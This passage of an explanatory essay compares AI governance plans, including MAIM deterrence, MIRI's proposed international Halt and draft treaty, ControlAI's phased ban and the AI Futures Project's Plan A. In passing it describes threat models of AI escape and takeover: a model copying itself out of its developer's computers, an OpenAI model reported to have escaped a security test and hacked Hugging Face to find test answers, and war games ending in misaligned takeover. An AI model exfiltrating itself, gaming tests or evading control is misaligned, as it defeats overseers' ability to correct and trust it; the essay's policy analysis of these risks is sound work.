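Barnett and Scher say that any one of these failures would stop the project from reaching its goals. If the project had an independent 90% chance of clearing each of the seven hurdles, it would have a 48% chance of clearing them all. At 80% each, it would have a 21% chance. But the hurdles affect each other. A larger lead gives the project more time for alignment, but it also gives China more reason to attack early.

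Aschenbrenner's proposal looks weakest on the risk of war. He models its offer to other countries on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules, and in return the US would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence against them. But China would be giving up its ability to resist, and nobody could force the US to keep its promise once it had an overwhelming advantage.

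The risk of misalignment is harder to judge. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and prefer an international halt to the other three scenarios they consider. Someone more optimistic about alignment would give the project better odds. But Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that the people running the project will recognise danger, and he describes officials making these decisions from ambiguous data in a "fog of war". A faster takeoff would make it harder to use the project's lead for the purpose meant to justify it.

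A national project that fails this test isn't necessarily worse than private development, because companies may also build misaligned systems, lose their model weights to spies or provoke a foreign attack. The better comparison is between one project and several.

### One project or several

A single project would end the race among American companies, so none would have to fear losing the market to a competitor by slowing down. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, risk usually rises with the number of teams. A merged project would also have fewer sites to protect, and the people in charge would answer, at least indirectly, to voters.

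The last advantage is less secure than Aschenbrenner suggests. He compares company bosses controlling superintelligence to a chief executive with a nuclear arsenal, and wants a "sane chain of command" instead. But Gibbons points out that the US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She thinks the analogy is a useful warning about giving individuals so much responsibility, whether in government or in AI companies. Copying the nuclear arrangement would move that responsibility from several people to one. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, but senators can't supervise weekly decisions in a secret programme.

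In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Forethought, 2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar found it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad, but leaned against it, largely because it would concentrate so much power. A government project would remove the rivals that might otherwise check an AI-enabled coup. It would reduce racing within the West but could intensify the race with China, and its prominence might attract more determined spies. Davidson and Hadshar thought it more useful to look for measures that would help whether there was one project or several than to campaign for a merger.

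*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. It warns that a careless central project could do more harm than the current arrangement. Designing safeguards in advance seems the most sensible approach, because the government might centralise AI development in a crisis whether or not researchers approve, and it would then have little time to design them.

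### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argued that if the US tried to build a weapon that could dominate its rivals, those rivals would sabotage it, beginning with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps bombing data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

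MAIM works only if states can see when a rival is approaching a dangerous capability and can stop it. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips in large data centres, but they doubt this will last. If training became more efficient as quickly as software does in the toy model's r = 2 case, a run that needed 100,000 chips would need about 1,600 three years later and would be much easier to hide.

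The two conditions also conflict with good security. A project has to keep terrorists from stealing its models while leaving rival governments able to inspect and damage it. Barnett and Scher ask whether projects will end up with that intermediate level of security. The measures Aschenbrenner recommends, such as sealed and guarded data centres, would make a project harder to see and sabotage. If the US adopted them, China might conclude that it had to strike before they were in place.

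MAIM is also harder to time than mutual assured destruction, under which a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is easy to detect. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival finishes, using incomplete intelligence about software. If it strikes too early, it has attacked another great power over a research project, but superintelligence may already protect the rival if it waits too long. A takeoff lasting months leaves little time to avoid both mistakes. Sabotage might also achieve little, since destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights elsewhere or what the researchers know.

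MAIM has the advantage of requiring very little trust. If takeoff is slow and training still needs very large data centres, fear of sabotage might hold back the most reckless projects for several years. Barnett and Scher are most interested in how governments could use that time, and ask whether states that already spy on each other's AI projects could move to an agreement with proper verification.

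## MIRI's agenda for an off switch and an international halt

Barnett and Scher wrote about the national project mainly to make a plan they oppose less dangerous. Most of their May 2025 agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, covers the alternative they prefer, in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. Their employer, MIRI, started in 2000 as a research non-profit and at first worked on alignment. It began moving towards policy in 2023 and now describes its focus as attempting to halt the development of increasingly general AI models.

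Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, far more than their own team could answer, and sort them by four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI.

### Four scenarios

In the scenario MIRI favours, Off Switch and Halt, governments would first build the Off Switch and later use it to impose the Halt. The Halt would last until researchers had good reason to think that development could resume safely, which might take decades.

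The US National Project is a race for superintelligence of the kind Aschenbrenner proposed. Under Light-Touch, private companies go on developing AI with little government intervention, much as they did in 2025. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers slow each other down through deterrence, as in MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the four scenarios on the risks they most want to avoid:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
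|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Loss of control means that AI disempowers humanity, probably killing everyone. Bad lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. The Halt does no better than Light-Touch on lock-in, because a government could abuse central control over chips.

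These ratings follow mainly from the descriptions of the scenarios, and no probabilities are attached. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a Halt, but this doesn't affect its ratings. The table therefore compares a Halt that works with races that may go badly. A Halt that several countries secretly ignored would deserve worse ratings. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) nevertheless repeats the conclusion that only the first scenario avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

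### Which premises the ranking needs

The ranking depends most on the claim that alignment is very hard. Barnett and Scher think it may take decades of work, and that a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction whichever country built it. If they are right, no country would gain by winning the race. But if alignment needed only two or three years of careful work, a national project with a long lead might solve it, and the Halt would lose much of its advantage.

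The misuse ratings depend on a separate claim that defensive technology often can't keep up with attackers, especially those with biological weapons. Someone who expected good defences would worry less about powerful AI spreading under Light-Touch. The high rating for war risk under a national project depends on the assumption that China would notice the project and respond rather than let the US build superintelligence.

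Takeoff speed matters less to MIRI's agenda than to Aschenbrenner's plan. Barnett and Scher assume that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and possibly much faster. A misaligned superintelligence would be just as deadly after an eight-year takeoff as after an eight-month one. A fast takeoff mainly means that the work has to start earlier, because governments couldn't negotiate a treaty and inspect the world's data centres in a few months.

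The agenda's last premise is that enough countries would agree to a Halt and could enforce it. Many of the 400 questions are attempts to find out whether this is true.

### Four of the questions

Which chips governments must monitor once a Halt begins depends on what counts as dangerous. If only training a new model from scratch is dangerous, governments can concentrate on very large data centres. If a little extra training, or simply running it for longer on each problem, could make an existing model dangerous, governments would have to watch much smaller data centres. Barnett and Scher also ask how much of the world's computing power is in gaming hardware, and whether people could repurpose it.

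**How can inspectors check chips they already know about?** If the owner lets inspectors see its code, they could use software to classify what the chips are doing. A military data centre would probably refuse, so inspectors might have to measure its power use from outside or limit the connections between its chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does, so slow connections can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Barnett and Scher want the least invasive methods that work, because countries are more likely to accept them.

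The third question is how the compute needed for dangerous AI will change. Better algorithms reduce it, so governments would have to monitor more chips every year. How quickly that number grows depends partly on whether algorithmic research needs many chips for experiments, which is also a central uncertainty about the software feedback loop. If researchers can make fast progress with few chips, a Halt is harder to enforce, and it may also be more urgent because an intelligence explosion is more likely.

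The fourth concerns emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers and starting to acquire money and computing power. Someone would have to find the copies and shut down the machines running them, preferably with more than one way to turn off each data centre. Barnett and Scher suggest preparing by making cloud companies verify their customers' identities and adding circuit breakers to systems such as stock markets and power grids. They also ask whether a US president would have the legal power to halt AI development tomorrow. A good response would have to change how governments regulate AI afterwards, since fixing only the fault that caused the emergency would leave the wider danger in place.

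### The draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's team answered some of its own questions with a draft treaty of fifteen articles. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused alone, and that another country might take a couple of years to catch up if only the US and China paused.

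The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of a technical body that handled inspections and daily administration. The main limits are these:

| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 operations | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve larger training runs, which may use only methods on an approved list |
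| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 operations | Nobody may do more than this much further training on a model that predates the agreement |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 operations | Nobody may train a new model with more than this |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Owners must keep the chips in declared, monitored facilities |

The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

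The ceiling of 10^24 is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared further progress to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

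Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, because 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in under three hours, whereas 16 would need two years. The plan would put clusters of more than 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take two years. Inspectors could find clusters using sales records, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

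The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on training across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. By the authors' estimate, the leading AI companies had roughly 5,000 technical staff in total, and only a few hundred people may have been critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new approach to AI might need just a few researchers with ordinary computers.

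Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If inspections, negotiation and sanctions did not resolve the problem, other members could, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

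### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues consider the research restrictions necessary because of a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued after the agreement began, a legal training run would produce better models every year. To keep capabilities where they were, the technical body would have to tighten its limits at the same rate:

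| Years after the start | Compute a legal 10^24 run would once have needed | Cap that holds capability constant | Equivalent limit on unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

After about fifteen months, anyone could legally train a model that would once have needed as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. During the third year, the limit on unmonitored hardware would fall below one H100. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

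Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would bring almost two years of the progress shown in the table at once, perhaps with little warning. But progress would probably slow during a Halt, because fewer people would work on it and they would have fewer chips for experiments.

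Existing models could weaken the research ban too. The draft allows people to run them freely because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think those models could do much to advance AI research. If the models in use when a Halt began could do a large share of that work, inspectors would have to examine what people asked the models to do. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be more invasive than monitoring training and might not be possible.

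### Building the brakes

Someone can doubt that a Halt is necessary and still want governments to be able to impose one. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes". He supports trying to learn how to align AI, and disagrees with people who would give up that work to campaign for a ban. But he points out that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing AI development, so people who accept this and still oppose any means of slowing down are in effect accepting that humanity would die in those scenarios.

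Suppose someone doubts that a Halt will be needed. She thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity's survival will require one, and a 30% chance that an Off Switch would work if it did. By her estimates, building the switch would reduce the risk of extinction by three percentage points. She should want it even though she thinks it will probably stay unused, unless building it would add a similar amount of risk through war or abuse. Barnett and Scher add that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, which worry many people who aren't concerned about misalignment.

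The mechanisms for a halt also take time to build. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip monitoring to take two to five years to develop. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places and governments may build secret data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026), another paper from MIRI's governance team, examines which events and technical changes could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later.

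*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a related argument without asking anyone to slow down. It wants governments to avoid overregulating now while building their capacity to act. Building that capacity has some support in the industry too. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, which is much closer to building an Off Switch than to using one.

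The argument supports some parts of MIRI's plan better than others. The draft's suggested early stages include hotlines, research on verification and advance notice of large training runs, which keep options open and require fairly little of governments. But a ban on algorithmic research is already a large part of a Halt, so a skeptic has little reason to accept it in advance. Without the ban, though, algorithms keep improving while the off switch is unused, and governments have to monitor smaller clusters each year to keep the switch effective.

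### Who would control the switch

Carlsmith worries most that restraining AI could concentrate power. He thinks the surveillance required to rule out secret algorithmic research around the world would be "extremely scary", much more so than tracking chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving one to ten people in control of it.

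That reply is strongest if companies are close to building a superintelligence that somebody can control. If they aren't, the surveillance is a definite harm accepted to help prevent a speculative dictatorship.

The draft's safeguards also protect the US and China much better than other countries. Each of the two can block the other, so neither could easily use the system for its own ends. Other countries have no vote on the Council unless it admits them, and the draft has no comparable check on what the two powers decide together. The Council decides by consensus and must approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either power could apparently veto an inspection of itself. The Council also reviews every Protective Action afterwards, and a country that had launched an unjustified attack could block a finding against it.

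Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both powers run their own intelligence efforts and share the technical body's data. Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies and giving their authority an expiry date. These measures would reduce the danger of abuse, but an expiry date is hard to reconcile with a Halt that may have to last for decades.

### Whether a Halt could last

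Carlsmith argues that the risk of extinction can make holding back better for a country than racing, provided its rival also holds back. In his example, the risk is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Many people think rivals would never agree to stop, because they see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

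Suppose your country values a world it leads at 1, a shared outcome at 0.75, a world its rival leads at 0.5 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so your country should rush too. Each side wants to do what the other does, which makes trust and inspections valuable. If the shared outcome is always worth the average of the other two, mutual restraint fails only when a country values a world its rival leads less than about a ninth as much as a world it leads itself.

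But this requires leaders to believe in the danger. A government that put the risk from rushing at 5% would rush regardless of what its rival did. For this reason, Barnett and Scher call persuading key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle to building an Off Switch.

Verification is the other obstacle. AI Frontiers' article argues that the US and China don't need futuristic technology to verify a deal, because they could give auditors full access to the major AI companies. That would make open cheating by those companies much harder, but it wouldn't reveal a secret government project. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning such weapons, which Carlsmith notes had no effective means of verification.

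He thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He is much less confident about decades, because algorithms would keep improving in secret. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A few years might be enough to solve alignment if it is moderately hard, but MIRI wants a Halt largely because it thinks alignment may take decades.

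Restarting development safely would be hard as well. An international body would have to judge whether a proposed system was safe, which could require a country to show its most valuable technical secrets to inspectors from its rival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the US lead in AI. Carlsmith takes this loss seriously, since the country that catches up may be authoritarian. The lead matters much less if a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it.

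### The cost of delay

A Halt would also postpone whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If superintelligence would end both, another year's delay benefits people alive today only if it cuts the risk from AI by roughly 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, a cut of 0.1 points is enough.

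Suppose five years of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and ten more years would cut it to 8%. The first five years would reduce the risk by two percentage points a year, which is worthwhile both for the long-term future and for most people now alive. The next ten would reduce it by only 0.2 points a year, which is worthwhile for the long-term future but not for most people now alive. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and favours a delay of at least a few years, while Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which counts only people alive today, usually supports a shorter delay.

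Delay might also improve safety less than this example assumes. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that safety research may work best just before dangerous AI arrives, which would favour stopping only when it is close. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell how close dangerous AI is.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Carlsmith warns against setting such a high standard without asking how quickly the risk is falling. Scher and colleagues answer that preparing for a long Halt leaves leaders free to end it early. Narrow medical AI could make waiting less harmful by saving lives in the meantime, but waiting would do more harm if engineered pandemics became easier to cause and defences against them didn't keep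 up.

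## Phased plans to prohibit or delay superintelligence

Scher and colleagues described in detail how governments could stop AI development, but said much less about what should happen during the decades of waiting. Other groups have divided the wait into phases. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for twenty years while they build institutions that could control it. The AI Futures Project would let AI keep improving under supervision but delay superintelligence by about ten years.

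### ControlAI's three phases

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Each of the plan's three phases needs research that is still incomplete. ControlAI names the research needed for the last phase, and the research needed for the first two can be inferred from what those phases require.

| Phase | Goal | Research it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Safety | National laws and institutions prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years | Tests that show what an AI can do before anyone runs it |
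| 1: Stability | International institutions keep the restrictions in place despite rivalry and rogue developers | Ways to verify that every country complies |
| 2: Flourishing | People develop transformative AI that stays under human control | A science of measuring intelligence, and AI that is safe by design |

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists four measures that countries could adopt immediately. The first two would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and abilities that could lead to it, such as hacking and automated AI research. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it won't use a banned ability. Developers of advanced AI would also need a licence.

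The ban on automated AI research targets the software feedback loop directly. Unlike MIRI's compute limits, a ban on a type of work doesn't get weaker as algorithms improve. But officials would have to decide what the ban covers. AI systems already write huge amounts of code at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told a Lawfare podcast in August 2026. Banning this work would disrupt much of what the companies do, but exempting it might leave much of the loop running.

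The ban on hacking abilities would also be harder to introduce now than in 2024. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo and his host discuss an OpenAI model that escaped from a security test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. A ban in 2024 might have kept companies from building such models, but governments would now have to take existing ones out of use.

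The requirement to test systems before running them depends on research that *A Narrow Path* leaves until Phase 2. Until then, regulators would need cruder rules, such as a cap on training compute, but a cap would not stay effective for twenty years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it would fall about 3.5 billion-fold over that time. Even if the ban slowed this to 1.5-fold a year, it would fall more than 3,000-fold.

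*The Direct Institutional Plan* is ControlAI's campaign to get these laws passed. ControlAI first designs the policies, then asks everyone involved in the democratic process to take a position on them. In a pilot lasting less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians backed the campaign, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. This suggests that politicians are more willing to discuss extinction than many people assume. But ControlAI had briefed fewer than 60 parliamentarians, and supporting a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting to shut down a profitable industry.

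In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is instead most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would use limits on compute and strict legal liability to prevent companies from building them. Companies could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. His plan therefore needs a way to measure autonomy and generality, which developers can increase after training by connecting a model to other software.

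### Plan A

The AI Futures Project became famous for *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and cause an intelligence explosion. The scenario ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It was a forecast, and the writers tried to choose the most likely next event at every point.

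The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled *Plan A*, has the same format but is a recommendation. It assumes that the US government follows its advice, then tries to predict how everyone else would react. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny". He thinks many ambitious plans prove unworkable when somebody figures out what would happen year by year.

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. Events instead go roughly as follows:

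1. In 2029, the US and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion. They stop new training runs for about six months while they set up monitoring.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train better models in monitored data centres, and both governments raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI that matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and use it to work on alignment.
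4. In about 2040, once they are confident that they have solved alignment, they allow superintelligence.

This is a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. World output grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The government pays everyone else a "citizen's dividend".

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Inspectors would find chips much as they would under MIRI's draft agreement. The team estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips and have the owners move them to licensed sites. Kokotajlo says the two countries could start today by switching the chips off and sending people to check that they are cold. Developing devices that let data centres serve customers but not train models would be much cheaper than keeping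 the chips off. He expects the first batch to cost less than $10 billion.

The plan assumes that China will hide the remaining 1.5% and use it to build superintelligence in secret. The team thinks this would take more than a decade, which roughly fits its estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, if the work would take a year at full compute, it would take about 19 years with 1.5% as much. Published research would shorten that, perhaps by a lot. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

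Under the plan, companies would publish the logs of their training data centres online, including how they designed, trained and tried to align their models. Customers' conversations and the model weights would stay private. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous mistakes, and rival companies would have a reason to report them. Publication would also make it harder for a company or president to give AI systems secret loyalties. Kokotajlo doesn't trust ordinary auditors to do this job, because a company could wait until they left or disguise dangerous work as safety research. He thinks publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

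**Limiting capabilities.** Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, while other countries watched and objected if something alarmed them. The long pause would come at human-expert level, based on the view that people could control such systems without fully trusting them. Guards would protect the data centres, their internet connections would be too slow for a model to copy itself out, and AIs from rival companies would monitor each other. Billions of these expert AIs would then try to solve alignment.

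If they failed, the rules would let the pause continue indefinitely, but secret projects and political changes would make that difficult. Alexander points out that even the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted for decades, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. This difficulty is the main reason the plan aims for about ten years. Kokotajlo says he might support a complete shutdown, which his team calls Plan S, if he thought a deal could last for decades. He agrees with ControlAI and MIRI that alignment may be very hard, and his disagreement with them is therefore partly about how long rival countries can keep an agreement.

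**Destroying the new chips.** If the deal collapsed in 2035, both sides would have far more compute than in 2029 and could race much faster. The plan would therefore give each country a way to destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. The US could also build its data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that an attack wouldn't hit either country's territory. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the MAIM deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues described, except that the rivals would agree on the means of sabotage in advance.

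The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. If they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, most likely because regulators approve a dangerous system that they believe is safe. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that the plan is adopted and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. All these numbers are personal judgements.

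His team has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten started with the US and China interested in a deal like Plan A, and these ended much better on average. That is weak evidence for the plan, because whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are aligned. The games are more useful for finding weaknesses in the plan. In roughly two games, governments restricted compute without making research public and learned little about alignment. A new US administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

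### The dry tinder problem

Tom Davidson is sympathetic to the plan, but in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* he argues that it could make an intelligence explosion much more dangerous. The plan holds back software progress from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres, and compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson compares this growing stock of compute to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

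The table shows how long an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take if the deal broke down later. The third column uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes the explosion five times faster, and the last column shows the results if the same increase makes it only twice as fast.

| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Fivefold estimate | Twofold estimate |
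|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 3 weeks |

Fourteen hours is hard to believe, and one commenter in the online discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that extra chips won't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. But even three weeks would be too short for most governments to agree on a response.

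Algorithms that companies invented and published, but that regulators judged too dangerous to use, would also accumulate, and a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to do the same, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another was about to.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly increase the danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A would remove the shortage and could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo notes that a shortage of compute also makes secret projects slow and easy to contain. If AI research is limited by compute, the deal would therefore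 be easier to enforce, but its collapse would be more dangerous.

Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat to destroy chips. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation, but under Plan A the country enforcing the deal is the one that expects it. If the US started an intelligence explosion in 2040, China could destroy America's new data centres, but it would lose its own in return. At that point in the scenario, the US has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Afterwards, both would rely on older chips in storage, of which the US has 80% and China 8%. Enforcing the deal would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

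They would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could quickly rebuild them. By then, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy before anyone checked it.

Kokotajlo replies that destroying chips is meant to be extremely costly, so that countries don't threaten it over a tariff. He says that if the US went ahead and nobody stopped it, other countries would probably have decided that the risk was small, and the world would have had several more years of alignment research. This answer is reasonable if governments do think the risk is small, but less convincing if they see a serious danger and can't bring themselves to ruin their own economies.

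Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if they needed them, but it would be very hard to persuade anyone to destroy a huge existing supply. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still leans towards more compute. He says that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to break existing safety methods. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need ten times more compute. Davidson admits that software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and he isn't sure which approach is safer.

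Another objection is that public research would help someone discover an algorithm that needs very little compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants governments to restrict what AI researchers can publish, as they do with nuclear weapons research. The project's side replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. MIRI's draft agreement is closer to the commenter's view and limits algorithmic research. The choice depends on whether a breakthrough is likely to work on small machines, because Plan A's inspectors would be watching the large ones.

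### Optimism about governments

Alexander acknowledges that the scenario assumes America acts wisely but requires its rivals to behave realistically. Critics question this selective optimism, and it does make Plan A hard to compare with other plans. A fair comparison would assume an equally good president for every plan, and a president who could negotiate this deal and resist the companies might also run a national project safely or impose MIRI's Halt.

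*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the scenario for being unclear about which parts are predictions and which are hopes. Kokotajlo agrees that the team could have explained this better, and says everything except the main recommendations is a prediction. The threat to destroy chips also has MAIM's timing problem because, according to the same paper, experts would first have to agree that an AI project had become dangerous.

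Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, objects that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the opposite is true. This is a reasonable point, since a slower pace gives regulators more chances to correct mistakes. But Krier's criticism does apply to the decision to keep building chips, which would be very hard to reverse.

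The terms may not suit both countries either. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want the deal because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Davidson shares part of this worry, arguing that if the deal failed and nobody destroyed the chips, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today.

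Kokotajlo answers that China probably steals many of the algorithms already, and that the US would keep more compute throughout. He also thinks Americans who don't believe in misalignment should still fear a war, or a president or company boss who uses superintelligence to take over the country. But he concedes that China's leaders probably expect their position to improve with time, and won't want a deal unless they change their minds or start to take loss of control seriously.

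Richard Ngo, another critic, argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the race with China does. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. One of his ideas is to let companies use at most 20% of their compute for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. The team's rule relating compute to speed gives a slowdown of a little under half. He expects China to slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American companies.

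### Proposals in US politics

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter in which AI company employees asked for pacing tools, came three weeks after Plan A and drew more than 1,100 signatures. Kokotajlo found the letter and the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic very encouraging.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training runs. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

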